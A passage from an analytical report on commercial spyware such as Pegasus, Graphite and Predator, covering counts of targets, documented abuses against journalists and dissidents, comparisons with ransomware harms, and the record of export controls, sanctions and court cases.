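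A seller that can see less than this can still do much to prevent abuse. NSO sells licences for particular territories and has long said that Pegasus can't attack American phone numbers, so it can evidently rule out whole groups of targets in advance. According to filings in the WhatsApp case, it had also disconnected ten customers for abuse.

### Counting targets and customers

The most reliable count of targets comes from WhatsApp, which found that NSO's customers attacked about 1,400 of its users through one flaw in its calling feature in the spring of 2019. WhatsApp could count them because the attacks passed through its servers. A later court exhibit listed 1,223 of them in 51 countries, including 456 in Mexico. Neither figure includes people attacked in other ways.

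The best-known figure is 50,000, the number of phone numbers on a leaked list that Forbidden Stories, a French media nonprofit, and Amnesty obtained. It is safest to read these as numbers in which NSO's customers had some interest, and the list certainly isn't a count of infections. Arab News' *Morocco files French libel suit over Pegasus spyware claim* called them numbers "allegedly targeted" by Pegasus, while NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio says that several key claims based on the list are false. Close to 13,000 of the numbers are attributed to Morocco, but Bautista and colleagues can't say how many of those phones it hacked. Eight of the numbers belonged to Morocco's own intelligence officers, one of whom apparently tested Pegasus on his phone 26 times. In 2021 Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list and found traces of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 had been successfully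 infected.

Apple has warned users in more than 150 countries about mercenary spyware since 2021, but it doesn't publish how many people it has warned. These are the countries where targets were, so the figure can't be used to count the governments that bought spyware. A single customer that targets exiles could account for a dozen of them.

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a count of customers in 2023, reported in IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says*, and a higher one in 2026, which UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies* repeats from Politico.

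| Source of the count | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| French foreign intelligence, 2022 | 38 | Countries it knew had bought Pegasus |
| Carnegie, 2023 | At least 74 | Governments that bought spyware or phone-extraction tools, 2011–2023 |
| NCSC, 2023 | 80 | Countries that bought hacking software or services over ten years |
| NCSC, 2026 | About 100 | Countries with access to hacking tools |

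The first British figure counts countries that bought the tools, while the second, as reported, counts countries that have them and may include some that built their own. Some of the 20 additional countries probably became customers in those three years, but perhaps not all. The NCSC also said in 2023 that hackers using surveillance software target thousands of people each year, which is more useful than the number of countries for judging the scale of the harm.

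Google's yearly review attributed 18 zero-days to spyware companies in 2025 and 15 to state espionage groups, including probable cases. Without those, the figures are 15 and 12, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These figures don't show how many people were targeted, since a customer could use one zero-day against ten people or ten thousand. The companies have also become better at hiding, as Charrier and colleagues point out, so the true number of zero-days they used is probably higher.

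### Whom customers chose

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul on October 2, 2018. The day before, Citizen Lab had reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was exchanging messages with Khashoggi about opposing the government. Amnesty later found that the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, was infected four days after the killing. NSO says its technology was not connected to the murder. No public evidence shows that the killers relied on what Pegasus collected, but anyone reading Abdulaziz's phone could have read Khashoggi's messages to him.

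In Poland, attackers hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in six months, by Citizen Lab's count, when he was running the main opposition party's campaign for the 2019 parliamentary election. State television broadcast altered versions of messages taken from the phone. After the opposition won power in 2023, the new prosecutor general told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Few governments have published a national total, and this one includes suspected criminals as well as people like Brejza.

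Morocco's intelligence service followed a sensible procedure for a bad purpose when it pursued the journalist Omar Radi. The former agent told Bautista and colleagues that his service turned to Pegasus only after bugging Radi's home and following his car had failed. Police forces are also usually expected to try less intrusive methods first, but this agency had found nothing against Radi and treated that as a reason to go further. Morocco also seems to have spied on its partners. According to Forbidden Stories' *Moroccan intelligence is believed to have spied on Spanish agents*, the targets included Spanish officers who were training Moroccan officers.

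The newest cases are in Serbia, where a student-led protest movement has opposed the government since November 2024. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, received a warning from Apple. Investigators found that attackers had targeted at least 14 people in Serbia, including protesters and opposition politicians, with advanced spyware in 2026, as local elections on March 29 approached.

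A student activist's iPhone was also infected without a click around the turn of the year, according to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that investigators also found a version of NoviSpy, which Amnesty had earlier found on phones seized by the Serbian authorities. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, called the infections the country's biggest wave of spyware yet. The targets mattered mostly to people in Serbian politics, which narrows the list of likely customers, though traces of Pegasus alone don't identify which customer was responsible.

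### The case for selling it

According to OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says*, NSO's defence is that it sells only to governments it has vetted, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that Israel's defence ministry licenses its exports. Spyware does solve a real problem for police, because tapping a phone line reveals little when suspects use encrypted apps, and seizing a kidnapper's phone alerts accomplices that the police are close. With spyware, investigators can read the messages while the crime is still going on.

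Some evidence supports this defence. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Pegasus had helped Mexico capture the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, and that European investigators had used it to stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring with suspects in more than 40 countries. According to The Record, the NCSC also accepted that some countries had bought such tools for legitimate police work, while others had used them against journalists, dissidents and foreign officials. The successes are plausible, but outsiders can't easily check how much the spyware contributed, because the people who know are mostly the sellers and their customers.

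Lawful uses are also bound to be under-reported. An agency that explains in court how it read a suspect's messages may lose the use of the exploit, and defence lawyers will want to examine it. Contracts and secrecy laws stop many officials from discussing the product at all. Criminal suspects who get a warning from Apple are unlikely to ask a human-rights laboratory to examine their phones.

This can badly distort the public record. Suppose that agencies hack 900 serious criminals and 100 journalists and politicians. If researchers examine one in 100 of the criminals' phones and one in four of the others, they will find nine criminals and 25 journalists and politicians. Nearly three quarters of the known cases would then be abuses, although the true share was 10%. The cases that laboratories publish show that abuses happened, but they can't show what proportion of spyware use is abusive.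 They can also leave out most of the abuses, as with 75 of the 100 in this example.

The 1,400 WhatsApp users whom NSO's customers attacked are a better sample, because they didn't come forward themselves. Citizen Lab helped to identify them and found more than 100 journalists, human-rights defenders and others in civil society among them, or at least 7%. The real share could hardly be lower, and it could be much higher because the figure excludes opposition politicians and people whom nobody managed to identify.

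The sellers and their customers could improve on this estimate, but they seldom try. Intellexa had not answered Amnesty International's questions about how it guards against abuse when Amnesty's *Angola* (2026) reported that a prominent journalist there had been hacked with Predator. A government could publish how many phones it hacked each year, what crimes it suspected and how many cases led to charges, without revealing anything about the exploits.

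## Weighing targeted repression against mass crime

Ransomware costs billions of dollars a year, while spyware usually costs its victims no money, so comparing them in dollars would make spyware look almost harmless. A harm profile is more complete because it describes six features of an attack.

| Feature | Closed spyware used against critics | Criminal use of public tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | Probably thousands a year | Millions, counting stolen records |
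| Severity for each | Loss of privacy, at worst prison or death | Loss of money or data, at worst death in hospital |
| How the attacker chooses victims | For what they say or whom they know | For weak security and ability to pay |
| Effect on people not attacked | Friends, sources and other critics fall silent | Customers and patients lose services |
| Chance of noticing | Low | High for ransomware, lower for quiet theft |
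| Chance of remedy | Low | Partial |

The crime column covers more than its heading indicates, because studies of ransomware rarely record which tools the attackers used. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) counted 374 attacks on American health care organisations between 2016 and 2021, which exposed the data of nearly 42 million patients.

Ransomware victims learn of the attack when the criminals demand payment. Blueprint for Free Speech's *New research paints a bleak picture of industrial-scale surveillance threats* reports that journalists tend to discover spyware months or even years later, when their sources may already be exposed. A company can also restore its files from backups and call the police, while a dissident may have to complain to the government that hacked their phone. Exiles can turn to a foreign court, but Knight First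 Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* explains that the attacking state can argue that human-rights treaties don't cover people outside its territory.

### Silence among people nobody hacked

In January 2021 Carine Kanimba, a Rwandan activist living in Belgium and the United States, learned that Pegasus had infected her phone. The spyware was probably active when she met the Belgian foreign minister to discuss freeing her father from a Rwandan prison. An infected phone could therefore expose a conversation with a minister whose own phone was clean.

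The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on more than 80 interviews that Citizen Lab conducted with exiles between 2019 and 2024. A Yemeni blogger in Belgium would start to write, think of her family and stop. A Uyghur activist in the United States said that friends and relatives had broken off contact because knowing her was dangerous. An Azerbaijani campaigner gave up her work to protect her health and family. *No Escape* (Aljizawi, Anstis and colleagues, 2024) reports similar effects among 85 women from 24 countries, including sleeplessness, depression and strained relationships. The two sets of interviews probably overlap, since both come from Citizen Lab.

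These interviews can't isolate the effect of spyware, because most of the attacks that participants blamed on their home governments were not technically checked, and many participants had also received rape threats or seen lies about themselves spread online. Abdulemam (2023), in *Digital Dictatorship*, comes closer by studying 16 dissidents from the Gulf states whose devices had been hacked. They filled in the Harvard Trauma Questionnaire, which scores symptoms from 1 to 4. An average of 2.5 or more suggests post-traumatic stress, and all 16 scored between 2.52 and 3.25. Two had stopped their work, six more had cut back, and 15 had changed how they worked.

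Abdulemam had no comparison group of dissidents who hadn't been hacked. Gulf dissidents often face detention and harassment too, so some would probably have scored above 2.5 without being hacked. Fourteen of the 16 carried on, so if the hacking was meant to silence them, it mostly failed, at least among people committed enough to take part in such a study.

An experiment gives better evidence about everyone else. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Before the political questions, a randomly chosen group read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online. Another group read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. Everyone then said whether actions such as joining protests for political change or helping Russia avoid sanctions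 were justified, or chose "prefer not to answer".

The reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points, from around 30%. Most of the effect came from the question about protests. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among the rest. Promising encryption made no measurable difference, so reassurance may not easily undo the fear.

An increase of 3.3 percentage points would mean 33,000 more silent people for every million adults. Because Karpa assigned the reminder at random, it very likely caused the difference. But the reminder concerned general internet monitoring, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. News that spyware had infected a well-known critic might frighten people more, or it might frighten only those who expect to be targeted next. Festic, Buchi and colleagues also found that data surveillance causes self-censorship in a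 field experiment with a representative sample, so the effect isn't limited to dictatorships.

Self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count the articles that journalists never wrote. In an interview quoted in Glanville's *Spyware threatens everyone’s right to free expression*, Citizen Lab's director, Ronald Deibert, compared spyware's effect to "putting sand in the machinery of civil society".

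### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Crime, like spyware, can threaten people and not only their money. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examined what happened to patients when ransomware hit American hospitals, using records from Medicare, the government health insurance that mainly covers people over 65.

Attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere, so the patients who arrive during an attack may be unusually healthy or unusually sick. The economists therefore compared the death rate of patients already in hospital when the attack began with that of patients who had left or died in the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, which would raise their death rate even without an attack. To remove that effect, the economists subtracted the same gap measured at similar hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's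 area.

The ransomware attacks raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of 3.74%. When Neprash and colleagues compared these hospitals with ones attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%, or about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.3 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the estimates slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but made them less certain.

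An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients may therefore have already been close to death, and the attack may have changed when or where they died. The draft also found larger effects in the most severe attacks, as one would expect if the disruption caused them.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the diverted patients. Their emergency departments can be disrupted too, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, but Neprash and colleagues found no measurable rise in deaths at these hospitals.

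The total number of deaths is uncertain. ThreatDown's *Ransomware Increases Hospital Deaths Significantly*, an article by a security company, quotes an estimate that 42 to 67 Medicare patients died because of ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021. Deaths among patients with other insurance would add to that. If, as assumed earlier for money, two thirds of the attacks used public tools and a tenth of those would not have happened without them, those tools account for only three or four of the Medicare deaths.

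No comparable estimate exists for deaths linked to spyware.

### Three cases that test the distinction

Spies and then thieves used largely the same exploits from the Coruna iPhone kit. The spies targeted a few selected phones, while the thieves attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited a malicious website. The kind of harm therefore depends on who uses a tool and why, and a closed tool that leaks can be used first for targeted spying and then for mass crime.

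EternalBlue's reuse in WannaCry may also have harmed hospital patients. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found incidentally that being affected by WannaCry was associated with a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. This is much weaker evidence than the American study, because the difference is large for an attack whose worst disruption lasted days, and hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates.

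Repressive governments can also use tools that anyone can get. Facebook linked one hacking group to the Palestinian Authority's Preventive Security Service, which denied wrongdoing. The group's targets included journalists, human-rights activists and opponents of the government, according to The Media Line's *Facebook Blocks PA-Connected Hacking Ring Targeting Journalists, Activists*. According to Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in Palestine* (2021), the group wrote some of its own Android malware and disguised it as secure chat apps, but it also used SpyNote, a publicly available program that could do more, including monitoring calls. On Windows it sometimes used two other public programs, njRAT and HWorm.

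In India, attackers sent at least nine activists, lawyers, academics and journalists emails designed to install NetWire, a commercial program for controlling someone else's computer. Amnesty International's *India Human Rights Defenders Targeted by a Coordinated Spyware Operation* (2020) reports that at least three of the nine were also Pegasus targets in 2019. SentinelOne's *ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence* describes a group that has used such off-the-shelf programs against Indian activists since at least 2012, aiming to plant incriminating files on their computers. SentinelOne said that the activity "aligns sharply with Indian state interests", as The Hacker News' *Hackers Planted Fake Digital Evidence* (2022) puts it, but didn't say that the government was responsible.

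Repression with cheap tools can still be severe, since a forged file that sends someone to prison does more harm than many Pegasus infections. But cheap tools are less reliable, because the target usually has to open an attachment or install an app, and a careful person may refuse. Zero-click spyware removes that defence because it requires no action from the target. Publishing a remote-access tool lets more governments attack their critics than selling Pegasus does, but Pegasus is more effective for the governments that buy it.

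The hardest case compares one spied-on opposition leader with ten thousand emptied wallets. Suppose that each wallet held $1,000, so that thieves took $10 million, and that the country has five million voters. Let *p* be the chance that the spying changes the result of an election, and *v* the amount that an honest result is worth to each voter. The spying is worse if

*p* × 5,000,000 × *v* > $10,000,000

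If *p* is 10%, an honest election has to be worth only $20 to each voter, and most people would surely value it more highly. If *p* is 0.1%, it has to be worth $2,000, and the thefts may well be worse. This leaves out the leader's suffering and the silence of supporters, which would count against the spying, and the distress of people who lost their savings, which would count against the thefts. The chance of changing an election matters most but is nearly impossible to measure. Nobody can say, for example, how many votes Krzysztof Brejza's party lost in Poland because his phone was hacked.

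### Whether the two harms can be added

Putting a price on an honest election will strike many people as a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Theft takes something that money can replace.
2. Repression damages something that money can't replace, namely people's ability to oppose their government on fair terms.
3. Two harms can be added only if they have a common unit.
4. Replaceable and irreplaceable losses have no common unit.

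If so, there would be no total for the harm done by closed tools and public ones, and comparing that harm in dollars would have been meaningless from the start.

The claim about theft is the weakest part. Mass crime also causes losses that money can't replace, such as the death of a patient because the hospital's computers were down. The claim about repression is stronger. Kaye (2024), a former UN expert on freedom of expression, told the US Senate that spyware poses severe risks to democracy, human rights and national security. But some political attacks do hardly any damage to democracy, such as a malicious link that a local councillor deletes without opening.

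Even if adding harms requires a common unit, people can rank very unequal harms without one. Suppose someone can't decide whether the opposition leader's hacked phone is worse than the ten thousand emptied wallets. If the two harms were exactly equal, one more emptied wallet would settle the matter. It clearly wouldn't, so they aren't equal in the way that two sums of money can be. But most people would think the hacked phone worse than ten emptied wallets, and many would think ten million emptied wallets worse than the hacked phone.

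Governments have to weigh these harms against each other anyway. A government that spends $9 million on hospital security and $1 million on checking journalists' phones has given each problem a weight, even if nobody discussed it. Officials who decide whether to disclose a flaw face the same choice when an exploit is useful for intelligence but also endangers hospitals. If they refuse to compare the harms, the decision is left to habit or to whichever agency argues hardest.

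One can try several weightings and see whether the answer changes, without calculating a single total. This table lists the worse option under each weighting.

| Comparison | Money lost | People attacked | Deaths | Damage to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit used by a repressive government alone, or by the government and then thieves | Both users | Both users | Both users, or equal | Equal |
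| Successful hacking of the same critics with off-the-shelf tools, or with Pegasus | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| One opposition leader's phone, or 10,000 wallets | Wallets | Wallets | Equal if nobody dies | Phone |
| All abuse of spyware, or all crime with public tools | Crime | Crime | Unclear | Spyware |

Whichever harm one cares about most, a leak to thieves never improves the result in this table unless it leads to a patch that cuts short the government's spying. The verdict on off-the-shelf tools also doesn't depend on which harm matters most, because the victims and the attacker's purpose are the same.

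The other two verdicts depend on how much weight political damage gets. Judging spyware more harmful overall than crime with public tools means giving that damage a lot of weight, because the crime has more victims and causes larger financial losses. That position is defensible, and the Kazakh experiment supports it by showing that surveillance can silence people who haven't been hacked. But the experiment measured survey answers, and whether they show that surveillance makes a country less free is still largely a matter of judgement. Prison sentences would be a useful further measure, but nobody has counted how many followed from spyware.

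Patching a widely used phone helps under all four weightings because it protects both government critics targeted by spies and other users targeted by thieves. How to divide a fixed budget between protecting hospitals and protecting journalists depends on the weighting, and a government that spies on its own journalists is poorly suited to choose it.

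## Whether limiting sales to approved governments restrained them

Spyware companies say they sell only to governments they have vetted. Limiting sales this way restrains those governments only if the vetting, or some outside control, also stops them from spying on their critics. Sellers, export officials, courts and groups of states have all tried to prevent such spying, but several of them also stood to gain from the sales.

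### What sellers check

A seller that screens its customers loses income whenever it turns one away. Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite, presented itself as the careful company in the industry. *Paragon Solutions Spyware* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a report that Paragon sought a list of allied countries where the United States wouldn't object to Graphite. The list reportedly had 35 countries, mostly in the EU. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Graphite had targeted about 90 of its users, and Citizen Lab later confirmed attacks on two journalists and two activists in Italy.

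Paragon cancelled its two contracts with Italy's intelligence services instead of investigating. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) repeats WIRED's finding that the company has no technical way to know whether customers misuse Graphite, or to disable those who do. Paragon says that Graphite stops working about 12 hours after a customer stops getting essential updates. If so, Paragon can cut a customer off, but it has to learn about the abuse from victims or the press, after the spying has happened. NSO disconnected ten customers, but outsiders can't tell how many it should have disconnected.

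### Export licences

Israeli companies also need a licence from the defence ministry for each sale abroad, but the ministry has its own interests. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after they got Pegasus. An Israeli licence is therefore evidence that a sale suited Israel, but not that the customer would behave well.

The ministry tightened its rules in late 2021, after the United States blacklisted NSO. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, it cut the list of countries that could buy hacking tools from 102 to 37. It also made buyers declare that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and that criticism of a government was neither. QuaDream, a smaller Israeli spyware company, closed in 2023, days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware, so it is hard to say how much the shorter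 list contributed to the closure.

A company can avoid Israeli licensing by selling from another country. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, is a former Israeli intelligence commander, but the company sold its Predator spyware through firms in Greece and other countries. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Greece has export controls too, and in 2022 its government admitted that it had licensed a sale of Predator to Madagascar.

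The Greek controls follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on which military and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 its members added systems for delivering and operating "intrusion software" to the list. Security researchers complained that the wording could also cover their ordinary work, and in 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The arrangement isn't binding and has no enforcement body. Each member, including Russia, decides whom to license.

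Export licensing had its clearest result in 2016, when Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence. The company then had to ask permission for each sale outside the EU. This hurt the company, which was already in trouble after the leak of its emails. In 2019 a new owner merged it into a firm called Memento Labs, and in 2025 Kaspersky found Memento's spyware in attacks on organisations in Russia.

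### American restrictions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and its competitor Candiru on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to supply them, and officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains. The listing doesn't stop foreign governments from buying Pegasus.

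The US listing hurt NSO. In 2022 the defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO cut about 100 jobs that summer, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. At a trial in 2025, his successor testified that the company had lost $12 million the year before. NSO has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), and its top priority is thought to be getting off the list, which suggests that the listing does harm it. But the skills stayed in the industry. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found that Hulio was involved in a network of cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues.

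President Biden's Executive Order 14093, from March 2023, restricts the American government as a buyer of commercial spyware. Access Now, a digital-rights group, quotes the order as barring agencies from using spyware that poses "significant counterintelligence or security risks" or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. Agencies largely judge their own compliance and report to the president's national security adviser.

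In 2024 the Treasury also sanctioned several people linked to Intellexa, and in February 2026 it sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, the Russian owner of the broker Operation Zero, together with his company and five associated people and firms. According to *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* (Underhill, 2026), the State Department took parallel action under a law against the theft of American trade secrets, which it had never used against exploit brokers before. The law applied because Operation Zero had bought exploits that Peter Williams stole from his employer. It wouldn't apply to a broker that bought its exploits honestly and sold them to a repressive government. Nobody has shown publicly whether the sanctions have reduced Operation Zero's business.

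### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 over the attacks on 1,400 users. In late 2024 a federal court in California found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded about $445,000 for WhatsApp's costs and $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found the punitive damages excessive and cut them to $4 million, nine times WhatsApp's costs, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. This brought the total to about $4.4 million, less than two thirds of NSO's standard price for one European licence between 2018 and 2020. The jury's award equalled the price of about 24 such licences.

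The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users, which NSO seemed to fear much more than the reduced damages. It had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and CyberScoop reported its argument that the injunction would keep the American government from using its products. Hamilton doubted that NSO would win its appeal, and in December 2025 she refused to suspend the order in the meantime (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware*, 2025). A year later NSO was still in business. Companies that ask a court to suspend an order have reason to exaggerate the damage, and Pegasus can also enter a phone by other routes, such as Apple's iMessage.

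NSO is appealing the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Eleven rights and press-freedom groups support WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The court has not yet issued a public ruling.

Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026)). Its evidence was a statement by one of its investigators, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Hamilton ruled in October that this wasn't clear and convincing evidence. WhatsApp had withheld details because they would show spyware companies how it detects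 them (Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026)). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. WhatsApp could submit more evidence under seal, but NSO's lawyers would presumably have to see enough to answer it.

People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have done worse in court than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal district. The court dismissed their case, an appeals court revived it, and the district court dismissed it again on September 30, 2026. Their lawyers plan another appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

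### The Greek trial and other victims in Europe

On February 26, 2026, a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including Dilian, of illegally accessing computer systems, breaking data-protection law and violating the secrecy of communications. They face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences until their appeal. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. It took the journalist Thanasis Koukakis almost five years to get that ruling, and nobody has established who ordered the spying.

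The verdict treats sellers as responsible for a break-in, which makes it harder for them to blame everything on the customer. But the court was in a country where the seller had offices and staff. A court in a country that only bought the spyware might not be able to hold anyone at the company to account.

Rijtano interviewed victims in Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Italy, and outside Greece none of their cases had led to a conviction. Authorities in Spain and Hungary refused to give even basic information, citing national security. In Poland, Krzysztof Brejza learned that the attackers had taken 85,000 of his messages spanning ten years. Criminal investigations there have been slow, but in December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus, as Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*.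 Tusk, who says he was among the targets, also alleged that NSO had full access to what Polish agencies collected. NSO has long denied having such access.

In 2023 the European Parliament recommended a fund for victims' legal costs, an independent laboratory to examine their phones, and a duty to notify people who had been under surveillance. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the committee that investigated Pegasus, told Rijtano that neither the European Commission nor the member states had followed up. Victims therefore depend largely on their own money and on charitable laboratories, and few will have a case strong enough to deter anyone.

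### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which about two dozen governments supported at first. They promised to control exports, supervise their own agencies' use of such tools and help victims. The code is voluntary and carries no penalties. Israel didn't sign it, and the governments that did include Greece, Italy and Poland, which have all had spyware scandals.

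Britain and France have since worked on similar guidelines for companies. European police forces are valuable customers, so the code could be useful if signatories refused to buy from sellers that supply abusive governments. No government is publicly known to have cancelled a purchase because of it.

### American buyers and owners

While these controls developed, the United States became a more promising market. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration halted the work in October, a week after the press reported the deal, to check whether the contract complied with the executive order. The Trump administration lifted the halt in August 2025. By then AE Industrial Partners, a Florida private equity firm, had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American contractor.

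ICE closed out the contract on January 20, 2026. On April 1 its acting director confirmed that its investigators had permission to use spyware and said that ICE complied with the order, but he did not name the product. In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its buyer, according to Delmarva Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). ICE may be using another company's product or getting Graphite through a third party.

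Outsiders have not been able to find out how ICE has used Graphite, Paragon's spyware. In July, Senator Gary Peters was still asking how often ICE had used it and against whom, in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). His staff first asked for a briefing in December 2025. 404 Media sued for the contract documents and received them almost completely redacted, after ICE let Paragon suggest what to remove. ICE says it needs spyware against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers, which may well be true, but an order that lets an agency certify itself in secret can't reassure people who doubt that agency.

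American ownership may also make the order easier to satisfy, because a tool from an American company looks less like a counterintelligence risk, even though Paragon still develops its products in Israel. The change of owner does not prevent a foreign customer from using Graphite against journalists, and the order also treats such use as a reason not to buy the tool.

NSO has taken a similar route. In autumn 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, and it then appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. The status of the purchase was unclear as of May 2026, and NSO was still on the blacklist in June. The company has told the court that it can foresee an American police or intelligence agency using Pegasus.

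In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three senior figures linked to Intellexa, not including Dilian. Two months later, the Greek court convicted one of the three.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of these controls can point to NSO's losses, departed staff and court filings, and critics to Memento Labs, Intellexa's many companies and Paragon's American owners. Both groups are right about the companies they cite, but their evidence is about how those companies fared rather than how their customers behaved.

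| Control | Who enforced it | Effect on sellers | Evidence of less spying on critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' own screening | The seller | Some cancelled contracts | Those customers lost the tool |
| Israeli licences | Israel's defence ministry | Fewer permitted buyers | None public |
| Wassenaar rules | Each member state | Hacking Team lost its general licence | None public |
| Listing of NSO | US Commerce Department | Lost a buyer and staff | None public |
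| Executive order | US agencies and the White House | Paragon's contract paused for ten months | Covers only American use |
| Operation Zero sanctions | US Treasury and State Department | Unknown | None public |
| WhatsApp injunction | A federal judge | NSO barred from WhatsApp | Disputed, after new attempts in 2026 |
| Greek convictions | A Greek court | Four people convicted, appeal pending | None public |
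| Pall Mall code | Nobody | None known | None public |

Tracking what former customers do next would be the best test of the two views. Suppose a blacklisted company loses 20 of its 40 customers. If 15 of those 20 buy from a competitor, only five of the 40 agencies have lost access to spyware. If none finds a replacement, 20 have. Governments rarely disclose such purchases, so nobody can do this calculation with real figures.

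The indirect evidence favours the critics. Britain's count of countries with hacking tools has risen since 2023, though perhaps partly because it now covers more than buyers. Pegasus was on the phones of Serbian activists in 2026, more than four years after the American listing. Paragon and REDLattice together earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29% more than the year before (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). Some of that came from REDLattice's other work, so the figure doesn't measure spyware sales alone. The company plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026, which will require it to disclose more but also give it money to grow.

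The best argument for keeping controls is that the trade might have grown even faster without them. The listing and the injunction did the most damage to NSO, and neither came from the company or its customers. The American government will be a less independent enforcer if it becomes a regular buyer.

### Why "sold only to states" isn't a safeguard

Selling only to governments keeps spyware away from ordinary criminals as long as the code doesn't leak. But the rule can't prevent political spying, because the people with the strongest motive to watch opposition leaders and investigative journalists often run the government.

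The customer also decides who counts as a criminal, so a contract that limits spyware to terrorism and serious crime won't restrain a government that can stretch both terms. Italy's parliamentary committee on intelligence found the surveillance of three activists lawful, while the activists say it violated their rights. In the United States, Representative Summer Lee worries that officials could use spyware against the president's opponents by broadening the definition of a domestic terrorist.

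A government can also hide the evidence more easily than a private buyer. It can classify the target list, refuse to answer a court and forbid its suppliers to talk. Elina Castillo Jiménez of Amnesty told Starks that, without an independent audit, governments themselves have to trust the sellers' assurances about who can see the data.

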